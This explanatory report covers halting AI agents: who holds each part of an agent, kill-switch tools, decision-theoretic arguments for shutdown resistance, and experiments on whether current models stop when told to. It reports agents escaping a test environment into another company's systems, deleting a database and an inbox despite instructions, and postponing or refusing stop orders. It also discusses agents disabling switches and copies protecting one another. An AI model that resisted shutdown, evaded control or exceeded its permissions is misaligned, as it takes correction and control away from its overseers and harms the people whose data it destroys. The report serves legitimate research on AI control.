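# Shutdown and Local Custody as Controls over AI Agents, from Personal Computers to National Infrastructure

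## What has to be stopped when an AI agent is stopped?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps with little human involvement. A chatbot answers a question and waits, but an agent built on the same model can search a company's maintenance records, prepare an order for a spare part and change a setting on a machine. After each step, the software returns to the model for the next one. Some people run agents on their own laptops, and companies run fleets of them on rented servers. Prospective buyers include defence bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

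An off-switch is any means of halting an AI agent, from a typed instruction to a pulled plug. Lawmakers and newspapers prefer "kill switch", a term from machinery for a control that ends an operation as fast as possible, even if this damages the equipment. The red button beside an escalator is an example. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, treats it as the simplest case: the hazard is in plain view, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it usually makes the riders safer. An AI agent has no single motor that a button can stop. Its parts often sit on different machines under different owners, and whoever wants to halt it must control at least one part. Each halt leaves something else running, so it matters which part is stopped.

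### The parts of an agent

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their files on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their files. Most of China's AI companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and anyone can download these open-weight models and build on them for free.

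Even a running model produces only output. If a user asks it to send an email, it "emits a request and nothing more", as Perez puts it, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. That program is the harness, ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The harness needs a machine, and the operator of that machine is its host. It also needs credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent use an account or service. The last part is the effects the agent has already set going, which are easy to forget because they are no longer inside the agent.

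A vendor can halt the model by closing one customer's account or by refusing everyone's requests. The harness then gets no new instructions from that model, but it keeps running and may still carry out instructions it received a moment earlier. It may also switch to another model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that if his connection to OpenAI fails, he can switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model from Amazon or Google, and finally to a Chinese model. Each switch requires an account with the next vendor, or a downloaded model and the hardware to run it, so an agent without such a fallback gets no new instructions once its vendor cuts it off.

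Halting the harness is cleaner, since nothing then carries out the model's requests. Perez thinks a halt can always work here, because the harness is conventional software and conventional measures stop it whatever text the model generates. The model stays available to everyone else who calls it, and any second copy of the harness stays available too. Nguyen says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere on the internet and is often spread over several computers, and he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. His figure fits the most basic harnesses, and commercial ones are much longer, but someone can easily start such a small program again elsewhere. His conclusion holds for a harness whose copies nobody can locate, but it is too strong for the ordinary case. Stopping an agent in a known building "could be trivially easy", as Michael Vermeer,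 a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in the same article. Someone can pull the plug or block the internet connection.

Cutting power to a machine stops everything on it at once, but an agent usually depends on two machines, one running the harness and one running the model, and different firms ordinarily operate them. A power cut may also destroy the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did. Security companies now sell less drastic tools. The American firm CrowdStrike says its tool terminates an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The tool addresses restarts inside one organisation but not copies of the agent outside it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies the specialised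 chips that run large models as the main point of intervention for halting AI activity on the scale of countries.

Revoking a credential stops an agent from acting on a particular service but leaves the model, the harness and the machine running. MuleSoft, owned by the software firm Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A company can therefore remove an agent's access to the payment account but not the calendar. But the harness may retry, substitute another tool or reach the same service by another route, and an agent that has already used one credential to create a second keeps the second. If an agent works under its owner's login, revoking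 that login also locks out the owner. Security specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* advise companies to give each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it.

The service an agent is accessing can also block it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no control over the agents themselves.

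Halting an agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, submitting payments or changing records. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, recounts that in July 2025 an agent belonging to the startup Replit deleted an entire live production database despite explicit instructions not to. Stopping the agent a minute later would not have restored the database, because repair is a separate task. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* distinguishes isolation, which cuts the agent off, from rollback, which returns systems to an earlier state. Rollback helps with a company's own records but does little about an email already delivered to someone outside the company.

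### Who holds each part

Custody means actual possession of the weights and the machines that run them, regardless of who legally owns them. Local custody is custody by the person or organisation that uses the agent. The table shows who typically holds each part in four common arrangements, though contracts vary, especially in national services.

| Part | Open-weight model on a laptop | Local harness calling a vendor's model | Fleet in a company cloud | Agent in a national service |
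|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The user, and everyone else who has downloaded them | The vendor | Usually a vendor; the company too, if it runs an open-weight model | A vendor, the service's operator or the state |
| Harness | The user | The user | The company | The operator or its contractor |
| Machine | The user | The user for the harness; the vendor or its cloud provider for the model | A cloud provider, on the company's account; often a different firm for the model | The operator, often with a cloud provider or vendor behind it |
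| Credentials | The user, and any outside service that accepts them | The same, plus the vendor, which issues the key to its model | The company's administrators, and the services that accept them | The operator, and other bodies whose systems the agent reaches |
| Effects already set going (who can reverse them) | The user, for files on the laptop; recipients, for anything sent | The same | The company, for its own records; customers and suppliers for the rest | The operator in part; nobody can give back hours of lost supply |

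Perez argues that in agentic systems the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop a part, but none can stop the whole. This fits the company cloud and the national service, but a person running a downloaded model on a laptop can stop the weights, the harness and the machine by holding down the power button. A fleet also has a part that a single agent lacks, the channel its agents use to communicate. In the July 2026 incident, this was a shared repository of software components that the agents were supposed to read but not alter. Perez notes that the channel was another place to intervene, one missing from his own list of sites. When both the vendor and the customer can stop an agent, which of them should do so is partly a legal question that can't be settled just by who holds the parts.

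### The power to stop and the power to keep running

"Controlling" an AI agent can mean being able to stop it, or being able to keep it running when another person, a company or a government wants it stopped. An agent's own resistance to being stopped is a separate matter, because it belongs to the agent rather than its owner. People can often stop an agent without being able to keep it running against others' wishes, as a great many learned at the same time in June 2026.

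On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department, concerned about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed that a narrow bypass justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic complied nonetheless, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. During the withdrawal, customers could still close their own harnesses, but they could not keep an agent running on Fable 5, even with a harness on their own computer. They could switch to another model or wait.

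A user who has downloaded an open-weight model holds both powers. No vendor can withdraw the file, and an order to the developer does not affect the user's copy. The second power covers only what the agent does on the user's own machine. An email provider can still close the account the agent writes from, and a court can still send someone to enforce an order in person.

Both powers also extend only to that one copy. A user who deletes the weights does not affect the other downloads, and the developer who published the weights cannot stop those copies either. Local custody protects a criminal's agent in the same way that it protects a small business from a vendor's sudden withdrawal. Each additional person who can keep a copy running adds one more copy that nobody else can stop.

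### When an off-switch is enough

Whether any of these halts is good enough depends on how much of the agent's activity the switch can stop, how quickly it works, whether it needs the agent's cooperation, and what state it leaves behind.

A switch's reach is the share of an agent's running copies and continuing activities that it can halt. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI now runs on phones, on laptops and across data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Her concern applies to a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, but not to one misbehaving agent in an accounts department, which may exist as a single copy whose location everyone knows. Any measure of reach therefore has to start with the copies that could do the harm in question.

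Time sets a stricter condition than the speed of the switch alone. The people in charge have to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the stop, and all of that has to fit inside the time the agent needs to do the damage or to copy itself out of reach:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time to harm or to copy, whichever is shorter*

One of Perez's scenarios is a trading agent that liquidates a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Even an off-switch that worked in a second would fail there. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga raised a similar objection to CrowdStrike's product, telling Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Some evidence of that difficulty comes from Anthropic, which tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Axios reports that half of the attacks were never caught and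 only 8 were caught every time. Because the attacks were designed to be difficult, the figures do not predict performance in ordinary use, but an attack that nobody detects makes the left side of the inequality infinite.

A switch must also work when the agent ignores instructions to stop. In 2026 an agent managed by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence division, began deleting her entire email inbox and continued despite many attempts to stop it. By her account, relayed by the America First Policy Institute, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is of little use while the agent can still use its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have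 lost access to its systems and have stopped all activity. The drill has to include agents working as a team. Typed instructions cannot be the last resort, but they remain useful because they are quick and let an obedient agent finish tidily.

Finally, the halted state has to be safe. For an agent that drafts letters, it nearly always is. The standard counter-example is a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check. Perez imagines an agent that has diverted electricity away from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. The plants would still be down after the agent was stopped, and their capacity would take days to return. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define the term. Whether an agent's halted state is safe depends on which part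 someone stopped and what they preserved. An abrupt stop can also disrupt office work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows built on it could be disrupted overnight.

This last test is in tension with the two that concern speed and cooperation. An orderly shutdown takes time and often needs the agent to finish or reverse what it has begun. Cutting the power requires neither time nor the agent's cooperation, but it leaves unfinished work at whatever point it had reached.

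## Why might an agent resist being switched off?

An orderly shutdown needs the agent's cooperation, and a well-known argument holds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to withhold it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps an agent achieve most objectives, which would make Turing's idea harder to carry out. Stuart Russell puts the argument this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains that even a robot that is indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from finishing its job.

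An agent might resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. In this literature, an agent "prefers" whichever option scores higher by its goal, and it "resists" shutdown when that option is to keep running. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites an experiment in which game-playing programs rewarded for curiosity learned to avoid dying. Death only returned them to the start of the game, but the start had become too familiar to earn them any reward.

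### From a useful means to actual resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised Omohundro's point in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and money, serve a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that resistance to shutdown does not follow from this thesis. An agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on against people's wishes would help it fetch the coffee but conflict with that respect, so its behaviour depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which cannot be determined from instrumental convergence alone. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

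He is criticizing the claim that AI could end humanity, and the argument does lack the premises needed for a conclusion that large. Far weaker premises can explain why a delivery agent might keep running for an hour after a stop order. The agent only has to give more weight, at that moment, to finishing the delivery than to obeying.

Training sets those weights, and in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár studied what training leaves undetermined. They suppose that an agent has learned a goal that fits everything it met in training, that all such goals are equally likely, and that the agent now faces a new situation in which it could shut down. If shutting down is best under one of these goals, swapping the value it puts on being off with the value it puts on a state the agent could keep returning to produces a goal that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future.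 Each additional state of that kind gives another goal that favours staying on, so the goals that favour shutdown can become a small minority.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training, and he expects a model that has learned to honour stop requests to honour unfamiliar ones too. His argument is a good reason not to read the result as a forecast, but it applies only if training included enough stop requests to learn from. Thorstad accepts that adding more could improve safety. Tests have found resistance in some current models and not in others.

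### Why a reward for shutting down misfires

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the term "corrigibility" for an agent's disposition to accept correction, and set four conditions for it. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

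Rewarding an agent for being off once somebody has pressed the button removes its reason to interfere only if the reward exactly equals what the agent expects from continuing its task. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent. If the reward is 8, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button, while at 12 it does better by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them. The designer would also have to change the reward whenever the task's prospects changed.

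Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the agent's goal so that it would always value being switched off and staying on equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, at best, this makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. According to *Absolutist AI* (2023), this balance is almost impossible to achieve. Even a perfectly indifferent agent would not be fully corrigible, because it would have no reason to repair a broken switch.

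### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the agent's goal instead. Their robot tries to do what is best for one particular human without knowing exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once and bypass the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human, who knows *U*, to let it proceed or press the switch.

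A rational human lets the action proceed when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. In every case, then, waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0. Its value to the robot is the average of that over everything the robot thinks possible, written *E[max(U, 0)]*. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose before it learns *U*, and the best it can expect is the larger of *U*'s average and 0. Waiting is never worse:

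*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

This is because the larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either one, so its average cannot be less than *E[U]* or 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, and the difference is the value of the human's knowledge.

Suppose the robot puts probability 0.6 on *U* = +10 and 0.4 on *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action if *U* = −10. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, measured in the quantity it is built to maximise.

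People make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at rate *e*, whether *U* is +10 or −10, the robot obtains the +10 with probability 0.6(1 − *e*) and the −10 with probability 0.4*e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.1 it is worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting immediately, and at higher error rates the robot does better to act without waiting for her decision.

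When the stakes are equal on both sides, the human error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile equals the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong. A robot that is 90% sure of its action has no reason to defer to a human who errs more than one time in ten, and a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. So an overconfident robot is dangerous even if it is not malicious.

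Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and find the same trade-off. The trade-off sometimes gives the right answer. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. A designer can't simply make the robot doubt everything, because in their simulations the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra doubt reduces its value more as the number of possible actions grows. In the game, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch. If it could learn *U* another way, it might disable the switch, learn *U*, and then decide for itself.

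A human can also look more error-prone than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces one cause to how developers collect training data. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them decline to choose. Someone who finds the two incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow, so a model that learns from her choices will treat her as an unreliable judge. If the model also treats its estimate of her values as certain, it never has reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting people record that they cannot compare two options, which restores the reason to defer to a rational human.

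### When neither side knows everything

The original game gives the human all the relevant knowledge, which is unrealistic for someone supervising a fast agent with access to thousands of files. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side part of the picture. In their main example an agent has obtained some code to delete files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

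| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2 on average. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. If the agent instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75, and no other plan does as well. The agent bypasses the switch half the time in this plan, even though both parties are rational and want the same outcome.

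Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. An agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Between those extremes, giving the human more information or the agent less can make the agent defer less often, and so can letting them exchange a limited number of messages. If either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Bypassing the human does her no harm on average in this model, because the model assumes that she and the agent have the same payoff. But a supervisor who sees only that an agent acted without asking cannot tell whether it was acting for her benefit or pursuing a goal of its own.

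### Agents with goals of their own

The off-switch game depends on the agent caring about the human's good. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considered agents in general. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that ordinary preferences make this combination very hard to achieve.

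Suppose an agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. It values continuing to run at 100 and stopping at 20, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone then has an expected value of 60. If interfering cuts the chance to 10%, interfering is worth 92, and if pressing the button itself raises the chance to 90%, pressing is worth 28. The agent therefore interferes. If the two values were reversed, it would press the button. Any preference between the two outcomes, however slight, gives the agent a reason either to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

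An agent without such preferences would avoid this problem, but Thornley's second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have them. The third theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, is that an agent that cares about the future may give something up now to control the button later, so good behaviour in the short run is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the long run.

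Most of the assumptions behind the first theorem are standard in decision theory, for example that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about the consequences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat a disgusting object than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. A request is also evidence, since people who urgently want an agent to stop may have seen a danger that it has missed. Thornley thinks an aversion to tampering would be difficult to train. Thorstad replies that it would need separate training only if the agent otherwise cared little about what people want. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement, which is in effect about how much respect for people's wishes ordinary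 training instils.

### Designs for agents that accept a stop

An agent that learns by trial and error might pick up bad habits from being interrupted. If operators halt a warehouse robot whenever it nears the loading bay, it may learn that the bay is worthless and start avoiding it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modelled an interruption as a forced change in the agent's behaviour and showed that some learners are unaffected. These are off-policy learners, which can estimate the value of the best course of action while following another. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a learner reaches the same optimal behaviour as it would without interruptions, provided they are kept within certain limits of frequency. This result doesn't show that the agent will leave the switch alone. Omohundro's argument still applies once an agent can work out that a particular stop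 will end its task.

Thornley proposes removing the preference that his first theorem depends on. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It can prefer a good five-minute run to a bad one, but it has no preference between five minutes and ten, so it has no reason to resist shutdown to gain the extra five. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents towards this in small grid-like games, where the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to choose at random between a short game and a long one and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they got. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

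Thorstad objects that an agent trained this way can forgo much of the available reward. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a thousand. An agent that picks between them at random, with equal probability, collects 500.5 coins on average, about half of what was available, yet it scores perfectly on both of the measures used in training. The loss grows without limit as the long game's payoff increases, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness departs from the everyday meaning. Losing this much reward is a serious drawback for an agent whose value lies in finishing long jobs.

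Benavoli and colleagues let an agent keep ordinary preferences about tasks but place obedience above all of them. They begin with an agent that earns a bonus whenever its state, on or off, matches the human's command. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, so three tasks worth up to 10 each require a bonus above 30, and an unlimited series of tasks requires an infinite one. But with an infinite bonus, the agent can no longer tell a good job from a poor one, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8. Their solution is a lexicographic order. Just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match, the agent compares its options on obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. *Absolutist AI* likewise recommends absolute constraints because they remove the need to balance rewards delicately.

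The model is weak because it takes the shutdown command as given. It rules out disobeying an order that has arrived, but it does not represent an agent that keeps the order from being sent. If an agent stops its supervisor from sending the order, its current instruction is still to stay on, so it satisfies its highest priority while continuing its task. Absolute priorities are also hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against killing, read literally, would forbid a robot to drive, because driving always carries some risk of death. They consider a shutdown order clear enough to avoid most of this problem, but they leave open how to build such a ranking of priorities into a working system.

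Conitzer instead makes shutdown the agent's main goal, an idea that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had explored before him. The agent sits inside two nested enclosures, an outer one that is as strong as possible and an inner one that is deliberately weak. Just outside the inner enclosure is a button that switches the agent off. An agent too weak to reach the button falls back on its second goal, being helpful, while one with dangerous abilities breaks out of the inner enclosure and presses it. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, the designer can set up a public web page and have the agent shut down as soon as anyone visits it on the agent's behalf.

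Conitzer's design removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown but gives it a reason to seek shutdown, which violates Thornley's conditions. The agent might seek it destructively, or first launch other AI systems to ensure it stays off. Conitzer proves that his design prevents dangerous systems, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must be able to use each dangerous ability to get through the inner enclosure before that ability becomes dangerous, so somebody must foresee every such ability. Abilities must grow gradually enough for people to test a system in between. The agent must press the button at once, and its makers must then stop building stronger agents. The last assumption looks the most fragile, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial motive to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again.

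### One switch, one human, many copies

Nearly all of these models contain one agent, one switch and at most one human who controls it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human in their model could represent the whole human race and the robot all AI systems together, but they leave the effect of adding even a second human to future work.

The incentives change when a vendor can stop an agent that works for somebody else. In the worked example, acting was worth 2 to the user. If the vendor presses the switch with probability *q* for reasons unconnected with the user's interests, leaving the switch alone is worth 2(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 for any *q* above zero. The agent learns nothing from the press about what is good for the user. An agent designed to serve its user faithfully therefore has a reason to evade the vendor's switch, unless its goal also gives weight to the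 vendor's authority.

Large numbers of agents create a different problem for the models. The original result assumes that asking for the human's attention has no downside, as Garber and colleagues point out. One supervisor facing a thousand requests an hour will make more mistakes, and in the worked example the agent no longer gains by deferring to her once she gets four in ten wrong.

When agents are copies of one another, it is not obvious what each would be trying to preserve by resisting shutdown. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. They ask whether this is one agent or eighteen, each with its own task and memory. Copies may have exactly the same goal, compete with one another, or do some of each.

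If an agent's goal is for the coffee to arrive, it does not matter which copy of the agent brings it. Suppose ten copies set out and each has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Switching off one copy lowers the chance of coffee by less than one in a billion. Switching off the last copy lowers it from 90% to zero. The agent therefore has almost no reason to resist a stop that applies to it alone, but a strong reason to resist one that applies to every copy. It also has a reason to make copies, in case some fail or are switched off. If each copy's goal is instead to deliver the coffee itself, Omohundro's argument applies to each copy separately, and none has a reason to protect the others.

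Whether an agent has reason to help copies whose goals are separate from its own depends partly on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its actions cause, so helping another copy is worthwhile only if the help has useful effects. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what its actions are evidence of, and helping others is evidence that similar copies, reasoning the same way, will help it too. Functional decision theory leads to a similar conclusion because it treats the choice as one that all agents running the same reasoning make together. Conitzer raises this as a danger for his own design, since agents that seek shutdown might go out into the world to help one another shut down. The same reasoning would lead agents that want to stay on to protect one another. He suggests wording the goal so that help from other AIs does not count,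 though he is not certain this would be enough.

Agents can work together without any such theory if doing so helps with their task. According to Perez, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident joined the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The rest did not join, so having the same developer and the same test did not make all the agents act together.

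The proposed designs only partly carry over to an agent that runs as many copies. A lexicographic agent obeys the command it receives, but someone still has to deliver that command to every copy. If each of a hundred copies independently obeyed with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them stopped would be about 37%. But copies running on the same weights are unlikely to fail independently. They may all obey, or all misread the command in the same way, in which case adding more copies of the same model as supervisors would help little.

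An agent that obeys a shutdown command may still be unable to stop everything it has begun, because it may already have created subagents that do not accept correction. For this reason, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. Their model also covers the case in which the human's command shuts the agent down directly, whatever the agent decides.

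## Do today's agents stop when they are told to?

Today's agents mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven recent models during software jobs, and the models refused or kept working in fewer than one in twenty-five cases. Earlier experimenters reported resistance in up to 97% of runs for some models. They used different models and tasks. They also worded their instructions differently, and one added sentence can be enough to change what an agent does.

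### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a job

Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents working on tasks, including their instructions, their messages and the results their tools returned. They cut each recording off at a chosen point, added a request to stop and asked a model for its next reply. They drew 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line jobs, plus 50 recordings from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. With seven models, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 tests.

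The simplest of the six requests began "Stop now, please." Four others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure in a live system that needed the agent's resources, a shutdown signal from a scheduler, or the cancellation of the task. The sixth was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text that models process. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for proof that the order was genuine.

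The proof was a digital signature that the operator made for each order with a private key. The agent's instructions contained a short code identifying the matching public key. At the agent's request, a control program outside the agent checked the signature and reported the result. The agent still had to decide what to do next, and it could also stop without requesting a check.

A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest single rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at about 0.3% or below on every set.

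These rates exclude replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, which an operator would be unlikely to count as successes. The share of clear stops was 96.8% on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. At the SWE-chat average, about 33 of every thousand coding agents ordered to stop would not clearly do so.

The three models with the highest average rates, Qwen, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, are all open-weight, so people can run them without a vendor who could step in. Openness does not seem to be the cause. Biyani and colleagues also gave nineteen models a single unsigned "stop now" request on each of 50 tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 stopped every time, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of tasks and the small Qwen 3.5 9B on 78%. Fifteen of the nineteen models failed on 10% of tasks or fewer.

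Compliance also depended on the reason given for the stop. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the requests that cited a failure in a live system, but with only 2.3% of those that cancelled the task. Cancellations had the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sets, perhaps because there is no reason to finish a cancelled task.

### Why some agents carried on

On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant replies. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and in only a few did the model use the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common explanation, at 26%, was that the task took priority. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". It also treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, although the warning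 included an instruction to cease all activity. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant replies contained no explanation. A separate model categorised these explanations, and a model's stated reasons do not prove what caused its behaviour.

Some of the non-compliance looks accidental. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases, the model said it would comply and then chose the command to postpone. The figure was 46% for the plain "stop now" request, which had the highest non-compliance rate on that set, so nearly half of that non-compliance may come from agents that picked the wrong command.

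Agents sometimes failed to comply even when they had proof that an order was genuine. About 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the control program had confirmed the signature. That share is high partly because agents on SWE-chat checked about three-quarters of all requests. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 5.4% of the orders it had verified and 12.3% of the rest. Because the agents chose when to check, this difference does not show that checking made them more obedient.

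The test instructions also listed postponing and refusing as permitted replies, and did not specify that a verified order took priority over the task. An agent that postponed was therefore using an option it had been given. A company that wants its agents to obey such orders could leave those options out of the instructions.

A supervisor who watches only for explicit refusals would miss most of the failures on the two benchmarks. Only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench formally postponed or refused. Most of the others issued the next command in the task.

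The timing of the interruption had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and more agents claimed to be nearly finished late in a job. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

### Orders that an agent cannot check

Before they added the signature, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text. Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%, compared with 11.7% when the signature was available. Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the unsigned runs counted every reply short of a clear stop as non-compliant. They were also much smaller, with about 300 replies per model on each benchmark.

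The share of clear stops is a fairer comparison. The table shows this share for Terminal-Bench and the results of a third experiment, in which the researchers hid a stop request in material the agent read during its task, such as a data file or code.

| Model | Stopped, signed order | Stopped, unsigned order | Stopped, request hidden in task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
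| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

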